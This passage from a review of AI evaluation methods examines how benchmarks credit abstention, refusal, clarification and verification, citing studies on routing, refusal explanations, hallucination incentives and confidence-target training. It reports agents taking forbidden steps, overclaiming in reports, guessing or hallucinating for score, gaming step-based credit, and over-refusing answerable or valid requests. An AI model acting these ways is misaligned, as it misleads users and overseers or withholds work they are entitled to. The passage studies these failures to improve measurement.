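The opposite failure occurs when a system correctly works out what the user wants but acts when it should have stopped. *Route Before Response* tests software that passes customers' requests to one of five services at a financial institution, such as account analysis or a protected operation. A full path consists of the service, the object of the request (usually an investment fund) and the outcome, which is to dispatch the request or to clarify, defer, hand off or reject it. Two identically worded requests can need different outcomes because only one of the customers has permission for the operation.

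One baseline picked the right service on 94.0% of 200 cases but got the full path right on only 41.0%. In 96 of its 118 path errors, it dispatched a request it should have stopped. These errors are weak evidence against the language model, because the researchers had not given this baseline the dispatch rules. A second baseline with the rules in its prompt got 95.5% of paths right. The researchers' system, in which ordinary code applies the rules, got 97.5%, but the difference from the second baseline is not statistically significant.

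The finding about measurement is much clearer. The researchers' system chose the wrong service ten times, for an accuracy of 95.0%. Judged on service choice alone, it would have scored almost the same as a baseline that lets most forbidden requests through.

Stopping can also be the wrong decision. In another experiment, the researchers disabled the component that identifies the fund or account in a request. This variant had a false-dispatch rate of 0% because it dispatched none of the 18 requests it should have stopped. But it also asked for clarification on all 22 valid requests that needed an object, so its full-path score was 45.0%.

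The full-path score also misses some errors. The researchers' system chose the wrong service ten times, but five of those choices didn't lower its score, because the requests had to stop anyway and the scorer compared only the outcome. A system that hands a request to a person with the wrong explanation could pass for the same reason. Catching these errors requires checking what the system says when it doesn't answer.

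### What a refusal has to contain

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) studies questions whose meaning is clear but which lack information needed for an answer. One maths problem defines $x$ and asks for $x^2 + y$ but never defines $y$. A model can invent a value for $y$, refuse but point to something irrelevant, or refuse and explain that $y$ is undefined. One of the paper's measures counts every refusal. Another gives credit only to refusals that correctly identify what is missing, so a bare "I don't know" scores zero.

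The last two columns below show allowed-route correctness with and without the content check. They are calculated from the results, assuming a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Refuses unanswerable ones | Refuses and explains correctly | Joint score, any refusal | Joint score, checked refusal |
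|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 58.4 | 50.1 | 68 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 64 | 51 |
| Abstain-R1 (3B) | 57.2 | 68.1 | 55.1 | 63 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.4 | 47.2 | 2.3 | 55 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 46 | 29 |

Abstain-R1 is a small model that Liang and colleagues trained to refuse and explain. It has the highest rates in both refusal columns, but it also declines 20.4% of the questions it should answer. Its joint score is slightly below that of the much larger Qwen2.5 32B if any refusal counts, and above it if the refusal must be informative. Requiring informative refusals sharply lowers the joint scores of the two smallest untrained models, because hardly any of their refusals explain the problem.

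Some of that drop evidently occurred because the models didn't know they were expected to explain their refusals. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5 7B refused about as often as before (45.9%), but its rate of correct explanations rose from 2.3% to 36.7%. A test meant to measure the ability to explain refusals should ask for the explanation in its instructions.

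The check also depends on who judges the explanations. In this study, a language model, o4-mini, compared each explanation with a single reference written by DeepSeek-V3. This may favor DeepSeek-V3 and Abstain-R1, which was trained on explanations from DeepSeek-V3. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may miss valid explanations that differ from the reference. For a small test, it is safer to list the missing facts that prevent an answer to each item and accept any refusal that names one of them.

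Liang and colleagues gave a bare refusal partial credit in training, 0.3 of the full reward, even though it scores zero on their strictest measure.

Clarifying questions need the same kind of check. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) reports how often an agent's question was the right one, and how often the agent also used the reply to make progress. Both figures are percentages of the times the agent asked, so an agent that asks one excellent question, uses the reply, and guesses every other time would score 100% on both. The figures help explain why an agent's questions fail, but they can't replace a score over all items.

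### Holding back and making valid claims

In longer tasks, a system can take a forbidden step and then ignore the result. *DMAIC-Bench* can detect this because it records both what an agent computed and what it wrote in its final report. Agents work through factory quality projects in which each analysis has a prerequisite. For example, before using measurements from a gauge, an agent must confirm that the gauge contributes no more than 30% of the variation in the study and can distinguish at least five categories. If the gauge fails, the agent should stop or take another approach. The benchmark's route accuracy counts any forbidden computation as an error, even if the report leaves out the result.

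By this standard, 13 models chose correctly in 92% of cases where the evidence allowed them to continue and in 19% of matched cases where it didn't. Quality-control experts reviewed 60 decisions by 11 of the agents, without knowing the scorer's verdicts. In 32 of these, the agent had run an analysis that a failed prerequisite ruled out. Seventeen of the resulting reports drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action. The other 15 withheld the invalid figure or used an alternative that the experts accepted.

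The choice of standard changes the picture considerably:

| Standard | Correct when the prerequisite failed | Correct when it held |
|---|---|---|
| Route: no forbidden computation | 17% | 90% |
| Experts' judgment of the decision | 50% | 75% |

The agents are worse at stopping than at continuing under both standards. The gap is 73 points under the first and 25 under the second, which uses the experts' judgment.

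Taking the right route didn't guarantee a sound report either. In six of the 20 reviewed cases where the prerequisite held, the agent followed the correct route but claimed more than its evidence supported. A joint score would require both restraint and a valid report. Twelve of those 20 cases meet that requirement, compared with only seven of the 40 where the prerequisite failed.

The right standard depends on whether the forbidden step does harm by itself. A capability index calculated from bad data harms nobody until somebody relies on it, so the experts' standard is closer to what matters for an assistant that only writes reports. When an agent moves money, the forbidden step itself does the harm, and a candid report afterwards doesn't undo it.

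The route errors also need cautious interpretation because an agent can write one script that runs both the prerequisite check and the later analysis. If the check fails, the record shows a failed check followed by a forbidden computation, even though the agent may not have seen the check's result before the computation ran.

The route results also depended on the instructions. When the researchers told agents that justified stopping counted as completing the task, GPT-6-Astra's accuracy in cases where it should stop or divert rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy in cases where it should continue fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy in the stop-or-divert cases was 23% with or without that instruction.

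Expert review is expensive, so the researchers tested whether language models could do it. They gave three models the same 60 cases and questionnaire as the experts. The models marked reports as acting on invalid evidence in 30%, 52% and 72% of the cases with a failed prerequisite, compared with 45% for the experts. An automatic content check that varies this much could easily change the ranking of the systems it scores.

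### The case for strict accuracy

Strict accuracy avoids nearly all of these difficulties because it needs only an answer key and a way to recognize a correct answer. Scorers don't have to agree on allowed sets, detect which route a system took or decide whether a refusal was informative. Two research groups scoring the same outputs can therefore expect to get nearly the same number.

It is also hard to inflate by declining to answer, and such inflation is a real problem for joint scores. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question had two versions, one with the correct option and one with a false option in its place, and models could abstain on both. The best model, ChatGPT Astra, scored 0.541 on abstention accuracy, the two-route measure from the survey by Wen and colleagues.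 A system that always abstained would have scored 0.50 on that measure and zero on strict accuracy.

Astra's score comes largely from frequent abstention. It abstained on 63.0% of questions that had a correct option and on about 74% of those that didn't. Abstentions accounted for roughly 0.37 of its 0.54 score, and correct answers for only about 0.17. Wilcox and colleagues therefore advise readers to consider both how often a model abstains and how much that rate changes when the correct option is removed. Strict accuracy would have made it obvious how few questions Astra answered correctly.

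The measure also shows how much correct work a system delivers. Helwig built a system that infers what the columns of an undocumented database mean. When recovering column names, it answered for 42% of the columns with an accuracy of 0.475, measured by overlap with human-written documentation. The same language model used directly answered for 94% with an accuracy of 0.223. Averaged over all columns, with blanks counted as zero, the selective system scores about 0.20 and the direct one about 0.21, so the selective system recovered no more of the documentation. Its advantage was that it left out many poor guesses. Helwig's own comparison supports this, since the selective system's descriptions were no better on the 283 columns that both systems described. Leaving out poor guesses matters a great deal if people will trust whatever appears in the catalog, but less if an expert will check every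 entry.

Strict accuracy is the right measure when every item must be answered. Suppose an office has to assign one of 50 codes to each incoming form before a nightly deadline, and nobody is on duty to handle forms that the system skips. Abstaining then fails the task just as a wrong code does. The answer key for that test should allow only answering, in which case strict accuracy and allowed-route correctness give the same score. If the two scores differ on another test, the test's author has judged that some items permit another route, and a critic should examine that judgment.

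It makes sense to report strict accuracy alongside the joint score, because the joint score can rise without any increase in correct answers. A further check is to rescore the results with no credit for abstaining. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for a method that helps models answer questions about photographs. The paper's main score counts correct answers and justified abstentions. On photographs taken by blind users, the method also improved all nine models under a score that gives abstentions zero and subtracts points for wrong answers. The gain therefore didn't depend on credit for abstaining. It came from fewer wrong answers, and strict accuracy doesn't capture that improvement when a model abstains instead of answering wrongly.

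The 100-item test shows how much that omission can hide. No system can score above 80 on strict accuracy there, because 20 items have no correct answer. G gave 58 correct answers and 42 wrong ones, while S gave 51 correct and 13 wrong. Someone choosing between them has to decide whether seven more correct answers are worth 29 more errors, and neither strict accuracy nor allowed-route correctness assigns a penalty to errors.

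## Setting the credit for abstaining and the penalty for error

The choice between Systems G and S from the 100-item example depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error subtracts $c$ points, G scores $58 - 42c$ and S scores $51 - 13c$. G scores higher when $c$ is below 7/29, or about 0.24, and S scores higher above that. At $c = 1$, G scores 16 and S scores 38.

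The penalty also affects how systems behave, because developers tune them to score well. If abstaining earns no credit and errors carry no penalty, even a wild guess improves the expected score.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns $a$ and an error loses $c$. A system with probability $p$ of being right expects $p - c(1-p)$ from answering. This is more than $a$ when

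$$
p > \frac{a + c}{1 + c}.
$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold that the scoring rule creates:

| Scoring rule | $a$ | $c$ | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 (always guess) |
| Full credit for every abstention | 1 | 0 | 1 (never answer) |
| Half credit for every abstention | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
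| Penalty of 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Penalty of 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |

An author who wants a threshold of $t$ can either set the penalty for errors to $t/(1-t)$ and give nothing for abstaining, or give $t$ points for abstaining and not penalize errors. Subtracting $t$ from every score on the credit scale and dividing by $1-t$ gives the score on the penalty scale, so both rank systems identically. But the results can look very different in a table. At a threshold of 0.75, a system that never answers scores 0.75 on the credit scale and 0 on the penalty scale.

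The calculation assumes that a system's confidence matches its accuracy. Under a penalty of 3, a system with 80% confidence in its answers would gain an average of 0.2 points per answer if that confidence were accurate. If only 60% of its answers are right, it loses an average of 0.6 points per answer.

### The incentive that item-based labels leave in place

Allowed-route correctness doesn't subtract points for errors, and it gives an abstention one point if abstaining is allowed and zero otherwise. To maximize its expected score, a system should therefore answer rather than abstain when the probability that answering is allowed and the answer is correct is higher than the probability that abstaining is allowed.

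Abstaining earns nothing on a question that is clearly answerable, so a system with a 5% chance of being right still gains 0.05 points on average by guessing. Labels based only on the item therefore reward guessing on every answerable question, just as strict accuracy does, however many unanswerable questions the test also contains.

If the system can't tell whether a question has an answer, the mix of items sets the threshold. Let $u$ be the chance that the item allows only abstaining, and $k$ the chance that the system is right if the item does have an answer. Answering pays when $(1-u)k > u$, or

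$$
k > \frac{u}{1-u}.
$$

The threshold is 0.25 when one item in five is unanswerable and 1 when half are. Half the questions in the Arctic test described earlier had their correct option removed, so a model that couldn't tell these from the intact questions had nothing to gain from answering, even if it knew a lot about the Arctic. An author who adds unanswerable items to a test makes guessing less attractive, perhaps unintentionally.

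Subtracting $c$ for every committed answer that earns no credit gives the author direct control. If $q$ is the chance that answering is allowed and the answer is right, and $r$ is the chance that abstaining is allowed, answering now pays when

$$
q > \frac{r + c}{1 + c}.
$$

On a question known to be answerable, $r$ is zero and the threshold is $c/(1+c)$, as in the table above. In the 100-item example, a penalty of 1 lowers G's allowed-route correctness from 58 to 16 points and S's from 81 to 68.

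A model-dependent label removes the incentive in another way. If the key says "abstain" whenever the model can't reliably answer a question, a lucky guess earns nothing and an abstention earns a full point. For a system that is 5% sure on an answerable question, the expected scores are:

| Rule | Guess | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 0.05 | 0 |
| Allowed-route correctness, item-based label | 0.05 | 0 |
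| The same with a penalty of 1 | -0.90 | 0 |
| The same with a penalty of 3 | -2.80 | 0 |
| Allowed-route correctness, model-dependent label | 0 | 1 |

The definition of "reliably" then acts as a threshold. *What Is a Clarification?* required nine matching replies out of ten, so under its labels a model that gets a question right eight times in ten gets no credit for answering it. A penalty is the better choice when the goal is to rank systems, because they are all scored against the same key.

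### How benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining and no penalty for errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten benchmarks prominent on leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so "I don't know" may still score below a partly invented answer.

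Kalai and colleagues also prove that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probability the system assigns to each answer being correct, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being marked correct and an abstention has none. They argue that this is one reason hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements, persist after so much work on reducing them. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, and replacing guesses with abstentions lowers those scores. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change because a few specialized hallucination tests can't outweigh all the others.

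OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the preprint for general readers, argues that improving accuracy will not eliminate the problem. Accuracy will never reach 100%, it says, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find. A model can still avoid errors on those questions by abstaining.

Comparing models by accuracy alone can be misleading, as results for two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but a penalty above about 0.08 points per error reverses the order. o4-mini is therefore the better choice only for someone who would accept about 12 more errors for one more correct answer.

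Some evaluations do subtract points for errors. The "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 adds a point for a correct answer and takes one away for an error. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, ranks models by a similar index. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set a record accuracy of 57% on this test in April 2026. But of the questions it didn't get right, it answered nearly nine in ten wrongly instead of abstaining. Those rates imply about 38 errors per 100 questions and a net score near 20.

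### Putting the rule in the question

A penalty that the system doesn't know about is hard to respond to sensibly. The 2025 preprint therefore proposes that each question state a confidence target, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for mistakes and zero for "I don't know". Some human exams already work this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, and students adjust their guessing to the stated rule. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

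*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) develops the proposal under the name "open rubric". A question has an open rubric if the test-taker can see how the grader treats errors and abstentions. The stated penalty for errors can be zero, in which case the model should make its best guess.

Their experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method for reducing hallucinations. The method has a model answer each SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agree. If they do, it returns the first, and otherwise it abstains. They ran four models with and without this method, and with and without a stated rule. Each cell below gives the average score without the method and then with it:

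| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

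Under ordinary accuracy, the method lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points out of 100, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, it improved every score whether or not the question stated the rule, so the penalty alone reverses the incentive.

For the "no penalty, rule stated" column, the researchers changed the method so that it never abstained and instead picked the better of the two answers. The improvement in that column shows that a developer can adapt a method to a known rule, but not that abstaining became harmless to accuracy.

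Stating the rule did change some results. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question included an instruction to guess, so its ordinary accuracy had understated what it could answer. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, by 21.8% to 20.2%, once both had the same instruction. Comparing two models' accuracy is misleading if only one of them is guessing.

### Two measures without a fixed penalty

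The c@1 measure of Peñas and Rodrigo gives credit for unanswered questions in proportion to the system's accuracy. With $n$ questions, $n_R$ correct answers and $n_U$ unanswered questions,

$$
\text{c@1} = \frac{1}{n}\left(n_R + n_U\,\frac{n_R}{n}\right).
$$

Peñas and Rodrigo's measure gives each unanswered question credit equal to the share of the whole test that the system got right, so a system that answers nothing scores zero. G scores 0.58. S left 36 items unanswered, counting its lookups, and scores $0.51 + 0.36 \times 0.51$, or 0.694. As Peñas and Rodrigo intended, the measure rewards a system that keeps its correct answers and replaces wrong ones with blanks.

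The threshold that c@1 creates depends on the system, however. Comparing the expected score with one more answer and with one more blank shows that answering pays when

$$
p > \frac{n_R/n}{1 + n_U/n},
$$

where the counts cover the other questions. For G the threshold is about 0.58, and for S about 0.38. A system that answers every question and gets 90% right should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, while one that gets 10% right should guess at anything above 10%. Weak systems thus have the most reason to guess, which is the wrong way round if people will rely on the answers. The measure also credits S's six false refusals as generously as its 16 justified abstentions.

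The Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) uses the probabilities that a model gives to every option on a multiple-choice question, including "I don't know". Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, defines it as

$$
\text{DCS} = (l_c\, p_c - l_w\, P_W)(1 - p_{\text{IDK}}),
$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct option, $P_W$ is the total probability of the wrong ones and $p_{\text{IDK}}$ is the probability of "I don't know". The weights $l_c$ and $l_w$ are normally both 1, so the score runs from -1 to 1. Suppose that two models each give the correct option 40%. If one puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", it scores -0.19. If the other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", it scores 0.12. Accuracy gives both models full marks, since the correct option is the most probable one in each case.

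Burns applied DCS to 12 benchmarks and six small open models. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The highest score was 0.19, from a model with an accuracy of 0.678 on the same benchmark.

DCS sets the confidence threshold for answering at $l_w/(l_c + l_w)$, or 0.5 with equal weights. The definition requires $l_c \ge l_w$, which would rule out any threshold above 0.5, but Burns gives an example with a threshold of 0.75. The score also doesn't reward a model for reporting its uncertainty accurately. If a model puts probability $w$ on "I don't know" and the rest on an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score with equal weights is $(1-w)^2(2p-1)$, so a model that is 60% sure scores best by putting all its probability on the answer. Because DCS requires the model's probabilities, it can't score a system that returns only text.

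### Do models act on a stated rule?

In the *Nature* experiment, the models abstained more at higher thresholds in all cases but one, though still not nearly enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency method, so they would have done better by never answering.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which part of a stated rule has an effect. Their prompts ask for a confidence level, announce points for each outcome and add general principles about honesty. When a model abstains, a follow-up prompt makes it guess, which shows whether the withheld answer was right. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.7. With GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts, removing the announced points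 raised the share of questions answered from 56% to 76% and the error rate among those answers from 36% to 43%.

The size of the penalty hardly mattered. The following results come from a test of extreme payoffs with GPT-5 mini, and the thresholds follow from the formula above, adjusted for the value of a correct answer:

| Correct / wrong / abstain | Implied threshold | Error rate among answers | Likely errors withheld | Correct answers kept |
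|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / -1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 41.8% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 / -1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | 44.5% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 / -100 / +0.4 | 0.99 | 42.5% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 / -1 / +40 | Never answer | 28.5% | 77.6% | 67.7% |

When the penalty for an error was 100 points, GPT-5 mini should have answered only if it was 99% sure, but it behaved almost exactly as it did when the penalty was one point. A reward of 40 points for abstaining had a much larger effect, but the model still answered many questions, even though abstaining earned 40 times as many points as a correct answer. It evidently responded to being told that abstaining was valuable, and did little or no arithmetic with the point values.

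Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separates these two effects more carefully. The study used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and placed the rule from the *Nature* article before factual questions. For 500 of these questions, Moon tested prompts with and without a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, adding that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it.

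Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the value of the threshold did. With a threshold of 0.75, stating the rule as point penalties gave 24% abstention, and two paraphrases gave 35% and 10%. Permission to abstain with no threshold gave 55%.

A model can follow the rule and still abstain at the same rate across thresholds. If its confidence is below 50% on nearly every question, it should abstain at all the thresholds that Moon compared. Moon therefore looked for decisions that no fixed level of confidence could explain, such as abstaining at a threshold of 0.5 and then answering the same question at 0.9. These occurred on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the model version. In a further test, the prompt gave the model its own answer, the probability that this answer was correct, and the scoring rule. Responsiveness to the threshold averaged 0.037, on a scale where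 a model that ignores the threshold scores 0 and one that follows the rule perfectly scores 1.

Moon tested only small models, and the *Nature* experiment shows that frontier models respond more. But Moon's result matters for any test with an open rubric, because a rise in abstention after the test's author adds a rule may come entirely from the mention of abstaining. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change consistently with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

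### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also apply the threshold in ordinary code, without retraining the model. The code shows an answer only if its estimated chance of being right meets the threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this approach with retraining, using the open model Qwen3-14B and a score of $1-t$ for a correct answer, $-t$ for an error and 0 for abstaining.

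Their simple filter asks the original model whether its answer is true and converts the reply into a probability, using 500 questions with known answers. Their selector is a separately trained component that learned from 8,000 examples to predict whether an answer is correct. The figures below average two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, that the researchers had kept out of the retraining:

| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Score on TriviaQA | Score on NQ-Open |
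|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt states the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | -0.141 | -0.279 |
| Best retrained version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | -0.023 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | -0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | -0.012 |
| Never answering | 0% | n/a | 0 | 0 |

In all three training runs, the selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the filter and made fewer errors. On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, every method did worse than never answering. The filter and selector had been calibrated on TriviaQA, and their probability estimates weren't accurate enough on NQ-Open.

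Moon found the same weakness. An external threshold calibrated on the test's own questions clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 0.5. But when Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than it would have by never answering. Code can guarantee that a system answers no more questions as the threshold rises, but not that answering them scores better than abstaining.

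### Training a model to follow the threshold

Terven and colleagues got inconclusive results from retraining with reinforcement learning, which samples several responses to a question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by about two percentage points, even for a version whose training reward had ignored the threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why earlier training of this kind failed and reports a version that works. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average of its group and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight responses abstain and two are wrong, each wrong response gets a training signal of -1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the division cancels the larger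 penalty. The model therefore gets almost no information about what the stated threshold means, except from the rare groups that contain all three of correct answers, errors and abstentions.

Without the division, the signals are -0.75 and -6.75, and the model can learn the difference. But very large penalties then dominate training and make it unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all rewards at threshold $t$ by $(1-t)^b$. This factor shrinks the largest penalties but doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, since it scales every outcome at that threshold equally. They raise $b$ gradually from 0 to 1, so the differences between signals are large early in training and smaller later.

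Raising the stated target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. Models trained by three earlier methods barely changed. On competition mathematics, a model trained on targets up to 0.90 also responded sensibly to targets as high as 0.95.

These findings may also explain the weak results for Qwen3-14B. Terven and colleagues had already left out the division by the standard deviation, but their reward of $1-t$ and $-t$ is the same as keeping $b$ at 1 throughout. When He and colleagues tried that setting, their model failed to distinguish the targets. The reward may not be the only cause, though, since one study used 504 training questions and the other used 30,000.

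The trained models follow the target much better on some subjects than on others. Accuracy of 81% at a target of 90% is already a shortfall. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the larger 30-billion-parameter model fell short of the target by 37 percentage points on average and scored lower than it would have by never answering. Meeting the target on easy tests proves little, because a model trained without any targets met all of them on school arithmetic by getting about 95% of the questions right. A test of compliance needs questions that are hard for the model but that it can sometimes answer.

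### Choosing a penalty when uses differ

No single penalty suits every use. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. A leaderboard with a penalty of 1 ranks systems for users who want an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Its ranking may be a poor guide for a hospital or for someone collecting ideas for a quiz.

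Kalai and colleagues reply that a test can state its penalty. If every system knows the terms, even an arbitrary threshold allows a fair comparison, and one system can be the best at all thresholds. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious system wins under some penalties and a bold one under others. Stating the penalty does make the test fair, but real users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so the test measures something that most conversations don't require. The compliance studies add a practical problem, because a model's score may depend on how the test's author worded the rule.

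Varying the penalty answers the objection more directly. If an author publishes the number of correct answers, errors, permitted non-answers and other non-answers, readers can apply whatever penalty fits their use. Reporting the penalty at which two systems swap ranks, such as 0.24 for G and S, also helps. Averaging over several thresholds is less informative because it can hide these changes in rank. On NQ-Open, the trained selector beat the simple filter on average, but it was ahead at a threshold of 0.65 and behind at 0.85. A system that adapts to stated stakes needs a separate run at each threshold, because the counts from one run only describe how it behaved at the stakes it was given.

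A test with labels based on consequences can give each item its own penalty. An author might want 95% confidence before a system states a drug dose, which requires a penalty of 19, and set no penalty for a trivia question. One wrong dose would then cancel 19 correct answers elsewhere and could decide the whole ranking. Multiplying each item's score by $1-t$ prevents this, since a wrong dose then loses only 0.95 points. But a correct dose earns only 0.05, so the total score barely reflects how often the system is useful on the items that matter most. Reporting high-stakes items separately avoids this trade-off.

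Large penalties also magnify the effect of grading mistakes. When a grader marks a correct answer wrong, the system loses the point it earned and incurs the penalty, a ten-point loss at a threshold of 0.9. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses by hand and found 40 correct ones that their automatic matching had marked as errors. They did not draw the sample at random, but such mistakes were still frequent enough to matter. In Moon's comparison of the external threshold with the "I abstain" prompt, regrading two or three replies per model would have erased the differences at 0.75 and 0.9. Before using a penalty of 3 or more, an author should check by hand a good share of the answers that the grader marked wrong.

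## Scoring verification, clarification and hand-off

In the 100-item test, System S earned 14 points for looking something up, because the scorer ended each of those items at the lookup. A real user would still need an answer. Answering and abstaining are terminal routes, which end the item, so the scorer can judge them at once. Verifying, asking and handing off are intermediate routes, so their value depends on what happens next. If a scorer credits the step alone, a system can earn the point by running a search and ignoring the result.

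*AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents that talk to a simulated user, describes failures of this kind. Some agents asked for help, received a correct, informative reply, and then produced a result that broke one of the task's original requirements. Others asked several questions at once and matched the replies to the wrong questions.

### Three scoring rules

A scorer can credit the choice of route, the final outcome, or the outcome less the cost of reaching it. Suppose that S goes on to answer after its 14 lookups and gets 11 right, and that each lookup costs 0.1 points:

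| Rule | Points from the 14 verified items | S's total |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 14 | 81 |
| Outcome | 11 | 78 |
| Outcome less cost | 11 - 1.4 = 9.6 | 76.6 |

Crediting the choice hides the three items that went wrong after the lookup. S would still score 81 if all 14 had gone wrong. The rule is still useful for diagnosis because it shows whether a system detects that it needs more evidence.

Crediting the outcome does not show whether the lookups helped. If S could have answered 10 of the 14 correctly from memory, the 14 lookups produced only one more correct answer. The test's author can check this by running S on the same items with the search tool disabled. Scoring the outcome also ignores the number of searches, so a correct answer earns the same score after one search as after 20.

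Subtracting a penalty fixes that, but somebody has to choose its size. At 0.5 points per lookup, S's total would be 71. A single total also doesn't show whether the system used computing time or the user's patience. The outcome is the safest basis for the main score, provided the author also reports the number of lookups, questions and hand-offs so that readers can apply their own penalties.

### When a check is worth its cost

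With a penalty of 1 for errors and no credit for abstaining, a system with probability $p$ of being right expects $2p - 1$ from answering. It could first run a perfect check that costs 0.1, and abstain if its answer fails. It then expects $p - 0.1$. Verifying beats answering when

$$
p - 0.1 > 2p - 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 0.9,
$$

and it beats abstaining when $p$ is above 0.1.

If an error loses $c$ points and a check deducts $k$ points, verifying is the best choice when confidence is between $k$ and $1 - k/c$. With $k = 0.1$, raising the error penalty from 1 to 3 raises the upper limit from 90% to about 97%. With no error penalty, this check never improves the score, because it only replaces a wrong answer with an abstention that scores the same. A lookup that supplies the right answer is more valuable because it earns 0.9 points whatever the system knew beforehand. With an error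 penalty of 1, it beats answering whenever confidence is below 95%.

Real checks make mistakes. Suppose a check accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers given with 70% confidence, 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The check accepts 63 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones, so about 91% of the accepted answers are right. The expected scores are:

| Confidence | Answer at once | Perfect check | Imperfect check |
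|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | -0.60 | 0.10 | -0.08 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The imperfect check is the best choice only between about 27% and 78% confidence. At 80%, it raises the accuracy of accepted answers (selective accuracy) to about 95% but slightly lowers the expected score, because it rejects a tenth of the correct answers and carries a 0.1 penalty. Reporting only selective accuracy would hide the lower score.

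### The odds formula

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a general rule for how much a check adds. The odds of an answer being right are $p/(1-p)$, and acceptance by a check multiplies them:

$$
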